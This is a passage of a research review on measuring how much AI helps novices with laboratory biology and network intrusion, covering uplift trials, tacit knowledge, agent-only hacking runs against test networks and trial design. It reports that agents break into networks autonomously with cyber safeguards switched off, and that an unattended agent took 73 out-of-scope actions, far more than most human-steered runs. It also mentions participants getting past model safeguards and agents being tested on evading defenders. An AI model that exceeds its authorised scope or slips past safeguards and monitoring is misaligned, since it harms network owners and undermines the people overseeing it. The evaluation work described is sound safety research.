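AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a more optimistic account of what novices can do with AI, which is more worrying for security. AISI writes that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a language model, and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

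AISI presents this as evidence that high scores on troubleshooting questions translate into practical help. The best models it had tested scored almost 90% higher than human experts on such questions. But AISI doesn't report the number of participants, name the task or the model, or mention a control arm.

The missing control arm matters most, because without a figure for novices working without AI, nobody outside AISI can tell how much of its participants' success to attribute to the model. AISI's statement would also be true of Active Site's trial, in which 53 novices succeeded at cell culture with AI and 42 succeeded without it. Most of the successes in that trial's AI arm would probably have happened anyway.

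Success may itself lead to heavier use, so the link between the two has the same weakness as the link between interventions and scores in the trial by Yu and colleagues. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link between use and success in cell culture. People who used the chatbots more had somewhat higher odds of success, by a factor of 1.39 for each standard deviation of use, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts AISI's finding.

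The British government described the finding more strongly than AISI did. In its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it said that AI was enabling people without expertise to do laboratory work that they could not have managed before. This is a claim about uplift, since it implies that these people would have failed without AI, and AISI has not published the comparison that would support it. The government also cautioned in the press release that the results come from controlled tests and do not assess real-world risk.

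AISI's better-documented result is that AI raised non-experts' odds of writing a feasible virology protocol by a factor of 4.7 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of success rates would be smaller unless feasible protocols were rare. AISI also had some AI-written protocols tested in a laboratory, and they worked. The instructions can therefore be good enough to follow, but a novice may still be unable to carry them out.

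AISI has published its methods for building question sets and grading written protocols, and says it aims to release more of its laboratory results. It withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is a good reason not to describe the laboratory task. But it could disclose how many people took part, whether there was a control arm and how many people in each arm succeeded, because these facts wouldn't help anyone repeat the work.

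## Why assisted novices fail in the laboratory

A novice who has a chatbot and still fails at the bench may have received wrong advice. The model may instead have been able to give the right advice, but the novice asked for it badly or didn't recognise it. Or the novice may have had the right advice but lacked the manual skill to carry it out. What a better model would change depends on why the novice failed.

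### Three chances multiplied

For a single laboratory task, the chance of success is roughly

$$P(\text{success}) = P(A) \times P(E \mid A) \times P(H \mid A, E)$$

Here $A$ means that the model gives the right advice when asked well. $E$ (elicitation) means that the person gets that advice from the model and acts on it. $H$ means that the person's handling, which depends on tacit knowledge, is good enough for the experiment to work. The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the chance that someone already following the right advice succeeds at the bench. The formula leaves out anyone who finds the right answer without the model, for instance on a website.

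Suppose each of the three chances is 50%, so 12.5% of novices succeed. A model that always gave the right advice would double that to 25%. If it also understood badly worded questions well enough that every novice got the advice and followed it, 50% would succeed.

Now suppose that the first two chances are 90% and the third is 15%. About 12% of novices succeed, almost the same as before, but perfect advice that everybody followed would raise this only to 15%. Researchers can't distinguish these two situations if a trial records only completions.

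A better model might also improve how people handle their cells, for example by spotting a problem in a photograph. This didn't happen much in Active Site's trial. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image, and that those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

### Seventy-seven people and one cloning task

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, went back to the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out how much the chatbots' wrong advice about DNA sequences and materials had mattered. Cloning suited their purpose because it starts with a decision that needs no manual skill. Participants had to pick from 17 supplied pieces of DNA the ones that would fit together into each of two products, then choose a method of joining them.

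In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, 56 made requests coded as correct, and 12 completed the task. A request was coded as correct if it included the right pieces, even if it also included several wrong ones. Many people hedged in this way and then used the wrong pieces in the laboratory, so the 21% success rate among those 56 doesn't show that the bench work was the main obstacle.

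Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person's choice according to what they had used in their last attempt.

| AI arm, cloning task | People | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

Under the original coding, 56 people appeared to have made the right choice, and 44 of them then failed in the laboratory. After recoding, 27 of those 44 turned out to have been following a plan that could not have worked. Excluding them almost doubles the laboratory success rate, from 12 in 56 to 12 in 29, although nobody's result has changed.

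If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen the right ones and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the control arm, and the difference would have been statistically significant on the trial's one-sided test. Wrong choices could therefore account for the lack of uplift in cloning, though 35 of the 60 would still have failed.

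With only 29 people in the denominator, the 41% is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

### Were the people who chose rightly also better at the bench?

The estimate of 25 successes assumes that the people who chose wrongly would have done as well in the laboratory as those who chose rightly. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know this, and describe 41% as the highest the rate could be. There is some reason to think that the people who chose wrongly would have succeeded less often.

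Participants who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at others. Across both arms, 26 people completed cloning and 23 produced virus. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about four people would have done both, but nine did. Scores on the non-verbal reasoning test also predicted success at cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling. Some participants seem to have been generally more able or more persistent, so those who worked out the right pieces were probably also better than average at bench work.

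If everyone had chosen the right pieces and method, there would have been about 25 successes, assuming the 31 people who chose wrongly would then have succeeded at the same rate as the other 29. At half that rate, the total would have been about 18. If none of the 31 could have done the bench work, it would have stayed at 12.

Coding people by their last attempt may also inflate the success rate at the bench. Someone who used the right pieces but failed because of poor handling might have blamed the pieces and switched to others. The recoding would count this as a wrong choice, although the original problem was manual. Nobody who succeeded could be counted that way. If five of the people coded as choosing wrongly had done this, the rate would be 12 in 34, or 35%.

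Novices with good advice might do better than 41% for two other reasons. People who reached the right choice late had less time to practise the rest of the procedure. Bad advice could also have misled the 17 who failed with a workable plan, since they still had to make decisions about the later steps and interpret their results, so poor manual skill wasn't necessarily why they failed. Twenty-two people in the AI arm made at least one nearly correct product, so at least that many could carry out the procedure at least once.

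The recoded counts cover only the AI arm, so they can't explain the absence of uplift without the same counts for the control arm. A chatbot's mistake reduces uplift only if the person would otherwise have found the right answer. People in the control arm faced the same 17 pieces without a chatbot, and 14 of them completed the task. If only 20 people in the control arm used a workable plan in their last attempt, compared with 29 in the AI arm, that would suggest that chatbots improved people's choices even though the advice was often wrong. If 50 did, the chatbots probably made people's choices worse.

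The two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but Hong and colleagues used the lenient coding, which may have hidden a difference in either direction.

### Bad advice or bad questions

A participant could choose the wrong pieces because of the model's limits or because of how they used it. Hong and colleagues emphasise how participants used the model. They found that participants easily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get accurate answers about cloning, which required the model to analyse sequences. Rodriguez and colleagues emphasise that the models gave wrong advice, though they had chosen to study this decision partly because they expected a model to get it right with enough context. A participant who left out some or all of the sequences could have received a wrong answer from a model capable of giving the right one.

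Participants could also discover their mistakes by sending products for sequencing, which they could do every day and which returned results within 24 hours. An expert who saw that a product didn't match would suspect the choice of pieces, among other things. A novice might repeat the experiment more carefully, or ask the same chatbot and get the same wrong answer.

Researchers could test whether novices failed because they asked poor questions or because the model wasn't good enough by giving the same model each participant's original question and then a complete, well-worded version. The participant's question was the problem if only the second version produced the right answer, while the model was the problem if both failed.

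Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the trial. The 2026 models also cope much better with poorly worded questions than the mid-2025 models did. Both changes should help novices, and the researchers expect that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. That seems likely for cloning, where many plans were unworkable, but a model's answers to questions from an old trial don't show whether a person would trust the advice or carry it out successfully.

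Current models still have trouble with less clear-cut decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records available at the time and had to choose a next step, which the researchers graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's own decision. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

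One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without thinking, but a novice probably wouldn't know which hint to give. These professional research decisions are probably harder than most of what Active Site's participants faced, and a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only reasonable one. But the results suggest that elicitation will remain a problem even for models that can reliably choose the right pieces of DNA.

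### The same problem without a laboratory

The study of on-screen biology tasks by Zhang and colleagues makes it possible to examine elicitation separately, because participants did no hands-on work. It used models from the same period as Active Site's trial, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding and design tasks. Each typically did one task, with or without AI.

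AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The published figure of 4.16 times as accurate seems to be an odds ratio, since the percentages themselves differ by a factor of about 3.5. Either way, the effect is much larger than any in the laboratory trials, and many of the people who benefited had no training in science.

Yet novices using the models often scored much lower than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, experts without AI scored 33%, and novices using the models scored 25%. On a multiple-choice test of practical biology, models alone scored 61% and assisted novices scored 42%. Manual skill can't explain these gaps. Safeguards probably don't either, since about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting around them.

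Assisted novices matched or beat the models on some tests. On questions about human pathogens, they matched the models' average of 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test in many subjects, they scored 28%; the models alone averaged 11%, and the best model scored 21%. People could search the internet, consult several models and take their time, while the models answered these questions in a single attempt. A few participants also found the exam's questions online, which may have inflated the human scores.

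Participants often hesitated to accept the models' answers, and about 83% tried to verify them. Those who deferred more tended to score higher. This makes sense when a model knows much more than its user, because a novice who overrules it will usually be wrong. But in the cloning task, a novice who trusted a mid-2025 chatbot completely could easily have ended up with the wrong pieces. Deference becomes a better strategy as models improve, so part of the elicitation problem may shrink even if users learn nothing.

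Confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When they said they were 100% sure, novices with AI averaged only about 45% accuracy, compared with about 35% for people without AI.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task for which all participants received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that with the supplied paper, participants had to read for the answer rather than search for it. If so, much of the usual uplift may come from AI's help in finding the right information. But the result is weak evidence because participants were missing part of the instructions and models sometimes refused to help.

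### How much depends on tacit knowledge

Many biosecurity researchers consider tacit knowledge the main obstacle for novices. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that the primary barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, which builds muscle memory and a feel for delicate procedures that nobody can get from the internet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) points to the many small decisions and fixes that never appear in a paper's methods section.

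The history of biological weapons partly supports this view. Living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them, and some well-funded programmes achieved little because they lacked experienced staff. If such programmes struggled despite having money, materials and time, a lone novice with correct written instructions should struggle more. On this view, a chatbot supplies more written instructions, which were already the easiest thing to get.

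In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak present SecureBio's case against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They object mainly that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. Some tacit knowledge is bodily, such as a steady hand with a pipette. Some is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't, and some is spread across a team whose members each know part of the work.

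Jia and colleagues estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. Jia and colleagues accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills, which are well documented, quick to learn and tolerant of mistakes.

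The evidence cited to show how common these skills are includes the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international synthetic biology competition each year. These figures are fairly weak evidence about novices working alone, because most of these people had teachers. They also leave out everyone who tried to learn the skills and gave up.

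Active Site's control arm is a better test, because its members had neither a teacher nor a chatbot. Half of them met the pipetting standard by about the third day, and 55% eventually succeeded at cell culture, a standard example of a skill learned from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say this result challenges the assumption that novices would find cell culture hard, though they had assumed a similar rate, 53%, when planning the trial. These results support SecureBio's claim about basic skills. They don't show that one person can acquire all the skills needed for a long project, and only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence.

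Novices can also pick up some physical skills without a mentor. Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had contributed to a partial erosion of tacit knowledge. In Active Site's trial, both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot in the AI arm. Watching someone do a task may teach more about handling than reading instructions. But the control arm could watch the same videos, so anything learned from them would raise success in both arms without adding to AI's uplift.

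The reanalysis of the cloning task weakens the tacit-knowledge view in one respect, because many failures that looked like problems with manual skill began with a bad plan. But it doesn't refute the view, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Mak was an author of both the reanalysis and SecureBio's essay, so the two aren't independent.

A further trial could test this disagreement by randomly giving half of a group of novices a correct plan written by an expert, including the choice of materials and method, and leaving the rest to make their own. The result would count everyone given the plan, not only people able enough to choose correctly. If 40% or more of them completed a task like cloning, bad advice would have been holding many novices back, and better models would probably produce substantial uplift. If only 15% did, about the same as in the original AI arm,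 better advice on those choices would change little.

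## What a person adds when the agent can act alone

Active Site's participants had to do all the bench work themselves, but in computer intrusion an agent can do the equivalent work. This could be used to argue against testing people at all. On this argument, agents now finish offensive tasks alone and a person steering one adds nothing that matters, so researchers could run the agent by itself without recruiting anyone.

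Agents now finish many of these tasks alone, including some that almost everyone in RAND's human trial failed. Whether a person still adds anything is much less clear. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the answer depends on which outcome is used, and the evidence for either answer comes from a single run.

### RAND's challenges, solved in under an hour

After the human trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, whereas people with chatbots had mostly failed to solve the harder ones in eight hours. Using the models cost less than $20 in total.

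The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only to get past hung processes. They conclude that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. That is probably right for these challenges, but they inferred it from the agent's performance and didn't watch novices use it. A researcher who has already run a trial on a challenge knows it has a solution, while a novice looking at a frozen screen may not know whether the agent has crashed, is still working or has nothing left to try.

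The re-test also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting the model run commands. RAND's participants had used chatbots built on 2025 models, while Claude Code used 2026 models and could run commands itself.

In one case, a model built on progress a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a security problem, since an agent could exploit a system whose owner hasn't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. It is also a measurement problem, because unless researchers reset the target between attempts, a later run can look faster and cheaper than it would have been from a clean start.

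### AISI's hardest network

In December 2026, AISI published results from a network that, unlike RAND's challenges, had no intended solution. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model could find and exploit its own route through a company network whose security design experts had reviewed. AISI built this cyber range, named Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

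| OpenAI model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

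Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model's success rate under these conditions is high. If the true rate were below about 78%, twelve straight successes would occur less than 5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's record is slightly harder to interpret because it leaves out runs that didn't finish. If any of those stopped because the model was stuck rather than for a technical reason, its true success rate is lower than the one in the table.

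The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results apply to someone with an unrestricted model, not to an ordinary customer. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes it harder to know how the models would have done from the intended starting point. The lack of defenders matters more for predicting real attacks, because an intruder on this network could be slow and conspicuous without being caught.

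Even so, this is about the strongest case possible for agent-only runs being enough. As before, $p_A$ is the agent's success rate working alone and $p_1$ is the success rate of people with AI. When $p_A$ is close to 100%, a ceiling effect keeps $p_1 - p_A$ from being much above zero, however skilled the people are. People might still have made the attack quicker or cheaper, but a trial of that would need a generous time limit, because at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have been unfinished after the eight hours that RAND and Yu and colleagues allowed.

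Some decisions don't depend on what people would add. OpenAI defines its "Critical" risk level in cybersecurity by what a model can do without human intervention or when given only a high-level goal, so an agent-only run is the right test. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach this level. A hands-on trial would have taken months and could hardly have changed that conclusion.

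But $p_A$ doesn't measure uplift, so researchers need to know how people do without AI on the same network. If an expert team could also have broken into Zero Energy every time without AI, the models would mainly make such an attack cheaper and available to more people. If no team could have, the models would make a new kind of attack possible.

### One agent-only run, compared four ways

Zero Energy can't show what people add to an agent that sometimes fails. The best available comparison for that is the agent-only run in the trial by Yu and colleagues. That run had the same conditions as the AI arm, except that nobody steered the agent.

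*Cyborg evals*, an essay on measuring people and AI together, suggests reporting the model's solo performance as a percentage of the combined performance. At 100%, the person adds nothing to that task. The essay proposes plotting this percentage for successive models to forecast when AI will fully automate a kind of work.

Applied to the penetration-testing trial, the method gives very different percentages for different outcomes:

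| Outcome | Agent alone | People with the agent | Agent alone, as a percentage of people with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 76 | 65.95 on average | 115% |
| Findings | 22 | 15.3 on average | 144% |
| Findings on an internal machine | none | 13 of 20 people | 0% |
| Out-of-scope actions | 73 | 25.3 on average | 289% |

Adding people slightly lowered both the score and the number of findings, so a company that wanted the longest list of weaknesses could have used the agent alone. The agent alone scored almost three times the average of the unassisted testers (26.75), so it clearly did much more than repeat what any competent tester would find.

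People were essential for reaching the internal network. On its own, the agent made substantial progress in the outer zone but never got beyond it. Fewer out-of-scope actions are another reason to have a person present, since 16 of the 20 assisted testers recorded fewer than the agent did alone.

The purpose of the test should determine which outcome is measured. For estimating danger, internal access is a better measure than points because it usually matters more to an attacker. By that measure, an evaluator who relied on the agent-only run would have called the network safe from this model, even though 13 people using the same model gained internal access.

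Yu and colleagues conclude that working with an agent makes deeper penetration substantially more common than leaving the agent alone. Their data can't support that comparison, at least not statistically. Across the 20 assisted tests and the one agent-only run, eight attempts failed to reach an internal machine. If steering made no difference at all, the chance that the agent-only run would be among the eight is

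$$\frac{8}{21} \approx 38\%$$

The agent would have had to fail four times in a row for the difference to be significant at a one-sided 5% level. Its score is no more reliable, because individual AI users scored from 12 to 135 with the same model. A second agent-only run could easily have scored well below their average.

More unattended runs would have been cheap. Each participant received 1,000 yuan, and the model cost about 5% as much. If model use costs roughly the same in an unattended run as in an assisted one, 19 more runs would have cost about as much as one extra tester. Setting up the network each time and checking the findings would have added to this, but a trial that has paid 40 people can usually afford it.

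Even twenty runs would have tested only one model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may need a person to get past the outer zone of this network when a stronger agent would not. There was a similar difference between models on Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and its successors always did.

### Steering and persistence

If people did help the agent get inside, that help may have come after the first foothold, when the agent was trying to extend its access. Yu and colleagues recorded 31% of all interventions in this stage, more than in any other, and 18 of the 20 people intervened during it. The unattended agent also got stuck there. However, people who got inside spent longer in this stage and so had more opportunity to intervene, which makes the figures suggestive at best.

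The definition of "alone" matters because in 614 of the interventions (54%), the person was responding to the agent, which had reported a result, met an obstacle or proposed some options. An unattended agent gets no reply at such moments and must choose for itself or stop. A short program that always replies "continue" might provide much of what the people contributed.

The evidence is mixed on how much a person adds when the agent can act alone. 0ca's agents came fifth in the NeuroGrid competition with human help that was mostly prompts to try something else, which a program could have supplied. RAND's researchers did little more than restart hung processes. But when the agent paused for an answer in the penetration-testing trial, people steered it more often than they approved its proposals. A program can't easily choose the next target or method, although a second AI model might be able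 to.

Researchers could separate persistence from judgement by comparing three conditions:

- an agent that runs until it stops of its own accord
- the same agent with an automatic instruction to keep going until time runs out
- the same agent with a person who can say anything to it

If the automatic instruction does as well as the person, the attacker needs patience but no skill. If the person does much better, attackers are still limited by the supply of skilled operators, and an agent-only run will understate the danger from attackers who have a skilled operator. A trial could also put both novices and experts in the third condition to find out how much skill useful steering requires.

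Most practitioners think agents still need them. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 87% of the 159 people who used AI for penetration testing said it required some human intervention, as did 46 of the 60 who usually handed over a whole goal. Only 38% of those who answered thought AI could extend an attack from one machine to others by itself or with limited checking. These opinions reflect the models the respondents had used, and a tester whose agent costs a few dollars may not have seen what the best agents can do.

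### Setting the agent up

Before an agent-only run starts, somebody has installed the agent, connected it to an attack machine and told it what to do. A novice would have to manage these steps first. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical users may still find installing and running Claude Code daunting, but they think the barrier is falling quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain the installation.

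*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), from the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, is the most detailed account of a beginner at this stage. It describes how one undergraduate learned over almost a year to use CAI, an open-source framework that lets a language model run penetration-testing tools. She had about six years' experience of operating computer systems but, apart from one university course on security, had never tried hacking.

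The study began in late 2024. The student first learned to set up and use the framework, then practised on beginners' challenges from an Austrian competition. She then attempted five challenges, ranging from beginner to hard, from the previous year's national cybersecurity contest. For comparison, Schachner and Wachter surveyed 29 people who had tried the contest's challenges.

They found that the agent made it easier for the student to get started by giving her an overview of the task, a structure for her work and guidance on what to do next. She also tried many strategies and spent little time on each. The help with getting started sounds like the onboarding uplift in RAND's trial, although here the agent could also carry out the steps.

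The study is very weak evidence of uplift. It followed one person, a student who also co-wrote the paper. The survey respondents reported their own solving times, and many of them had used AI, so they weren't a control group. The student's progress may owe as much to a year of practice as to the agent. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge most of these problems, and they refused to run significance tests because a single person is neither a sample nor an average.

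The study is more useful as a record of a beginner's progress from installation onwards, whereas RAND's re-test started with people who already knew how to get an agent running. A larger trial could give novices a bare computer and a goal, and measure how many have an agent attacking the target after an hour, a day or a week. If almost all of them do, agent-only results are a fair guide to what novices could achieve. If half give up during installation, those results overstate the immediate danger from novices, though this may soon change.

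Safeguards are another obstacle that agent-only runs often remove in advance. AISI disabled them for Zero Energy, which makes sense when the aim is to measure a model's maximum capability. In RAND's human trial, where the models kept their safeguards, refusals were common. Only a trial with people can show whether ordinary people give up after a refusal, switch to a different model or find some other way to continue.

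### Targets that an agent can't yet beat

Once an agent succeeds every time, a trial on the same target can't show what a person adds to its success rate. Harder targets still leave room for improvement, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, suggests where these might be. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% in the company's short network-attack exercises but only 52% in its evasion exercises, which involve getting past defences without detection. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 51% in evasion, so a large improvement in other skills had hardly affected this one.

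Irregular also reports that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, since Zero Energy followed many of the practices that security experts recommend, but the two organisations used different targets, and the models on AISI's network had a head start and no defenders to avoid. Success on one test may not predict success on another. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's short network exercises but failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

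Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include active defenders who can notice and respond to an attack. In such a test, an operator might help an agent, for example by telling it to slow down after a suspicious failure, or might slow it down at the wrong moment. Runs on undefended networks can't test this, because caution has no benefit there.

Defenders would make the comparison more expensive and less precise, because the result would depend on how good they were. If the agent-only runs faced a tired team and the assisted testers a fresh one, the person's contribution would look too small. Researchers would have to assign defenders at random as well, and decide whether the defenders may use AI. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out whatever AI adds to defence.

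### Trials that compare one model with another

The spread of AI has created a different problem for hands-on trials because skilled people may now refuse to work without it. METR ran into this in its research on software developers. Its first trial, with data from early 2025, found that experienced developers took about 20% longer when they used AI. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do some of their tasks without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

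The developers who refuse are probably the ones who gain most from AI, so losing them makes the estimated benefit too small. METR (2026) expects this bias to grow as models improve and developers expect more from them. The new trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150, which probably put off some developers. Becker and colleagues also had trouble measuring time because some developers ran several agents at once on different tasks, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

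Penetration testers could easily respond in the same way, since nearly all of those surveyed by Yu and colleagues already use AI. A future trial that asks half of its participants to work without AI for eight hours may attract mainly testers who don't mind doing so, and AI may make the least difference to their work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everybody AI. The task had nothing to do with hacking. Participants had to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours, counting only the time that they were actively working. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them

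$$\frac{8}{4.4} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast.

Counting only the operator's active time suits work with agents. An operator may give an instruction, leave for three hours while the agent works, and come back to read the result. A trial based on clock time would count all three hours as the operator's work. But active time excludes the agent's working time, which matters in an intrusion because every extra hour gives defenders another chance to detect it.

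The speed-up also depends on the level of performance at which researchers compare the two groups. Suppose people with the older model do most of their work in five hours and make only small improvements in the last three. If people with the newer model reach that five-hour level in four hours, they are 1.25 times as fast at that level, even if a comparison at the eight-hour level gives 1.8. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the level in advance or reporting the whole curve.

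The design gives up the control arm without AI, and with it any direct estimate of uplift in the sense used so far. If $p_0$ is the success rate without AI, and $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the rates with the two models, then

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_0 = (p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) + (p_{\text{old}} - p_0)$$

A trial that compares two models measures only the difference between them, not how much either adds to what a person could do unaided. Suppose 40% of testers get into a network with an older agent and 60% with a newer one. The newer agent adds 20 percentage points over the older one, but its total uplift is 55 points if 5% of testers would get in unaided, and 30 points if 30% would. If two agents were equally dangerous, the trial would show no difference, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that neither is dangerous.

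Researchers could take the second bracket from an earlier trial that had a control arm. The sum would then depend on how closely the trials match. Both trials would need the same task and similar participants, and the older model would have to behave as it did in the earlier trial, although its developer may have updated or withdrawn it. The total would also include the uncertainty of both estimates.

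The first bracket may be the more useful figure for a company deciding whether to release a model, because attackers can already use the older model and the decision affects only what the new one would add. METR notes that giving some participants another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited them. This design also avoids the floor effect of a control arm in which nobody succeeds, as long as some people succeed with the older model.

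An intrusion trial could add agent-only runs to this design by assigning each tester one of two agents and also running each agent alone several times. If the newer agent did much better alone than the older one, but testers did equally well with either, the newer agent would be replacing skills the testers already had. It would then mainly help attackers who lack those skills, so a trial that recruited only experienced testers would miss the gain.

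## Who stands in for the attacker

Researchers can't recruit real attackers for a trial, so other people stand in for them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that these proxies are usually students, professionals or specialists, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed with researchers were partly about worst-case misuse. Even so, the researchers mostly recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations.

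*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends that researchers first describe who the attacker is, what they want and what they can afford, then choose the equipment and the measure of success to match. For a lone amateur, success might mean completing a task with poor materials and no new equipment.

### Who counts as a novice

The trials drew on very different groups of people.

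| Trial | Participants | How the researchers defined or sorted them |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people from the Boston area, 81% of them undergraduates | At most two weeks of hands-on work in the main laboratory methods |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 Los Alamos employees | No experience of laboratory biology |
| Wan and colleagues | 62 Meta employees | Their own account of their experience in offensive security |
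| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people below expert level | Skill tiers, including novices and technical participants |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 testers from a public call | CVs and project records |

A biology student who has never held a pipette counts as a novice under Hong and colleagues' rule, which limits only practical experience. Half of their participants came from biological fields. Such a student can ask a chatbot better questions than a history student can and is more likely to notice a wrong answer, which should increase the uplift. But the student also gets more out of an ordinary website, which should reduce it. Hong and colleagues found no significant evidence that earlier biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture (p = 0.27). The test was weak because 84% of participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale.

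A programmer with no security training is harder to classify. Wan and colleagues counted everyone without offensive security experience as a novice, whatever their job, so a senior software engineer at Meta could be one. RAND's trial would probably have counted the same engineer as a technical participant. Meta's novices may therefore have been more like RAND's technical participants than its novices.

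Agents have made the definition even less stable. Sperisen and colleagues point out that low-skilled attackers, or script kiddies, used to depend on code from more skilled programmers, whereas Claude Code can write and run it on demand. In a trial with agents, a person's ability to install and direct one may matter more than whether they have studied hacking. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and similarly concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk from low-risk attackers, but orchestration, roughly how well they organise the work, now does. However, this sample leaves out the attackers Anthropic didn't catch, who may have been more skilled.

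SRI, an American research institute, recruited hackers for experiments on attackers' biases through Discord, social media, university clubs and conference mailing lists. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* compares two ways of checking such volunteers' skills. People with the OSCP, a certificate in penetration testing, got further in a hacking experiment than people without it (p = 0.002). Scores on a skills test correlated moderately with progress (0.34), and adding the test to the certificate explained a further 5.2% of the variation in progress. Requiring the certificate is a quick way to screen volunteers, but it excludes capable hackers who never took the exam, who may include many real attackers. The study recommends using both the certificate and the test.

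### Pay, training and attendance

Yu and colleagues paid each tester 1,000 yuan (about $150), or roughly $19 an hour. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, an advertisement for a Stanford University study, offers expert hackers a flat $2,000 for about ten hours, which is about ten times the hourly rate. Wages differ between China and the United States, but the gap suggests that a trial of elite hackers would need a much larger budget for the same number of people.

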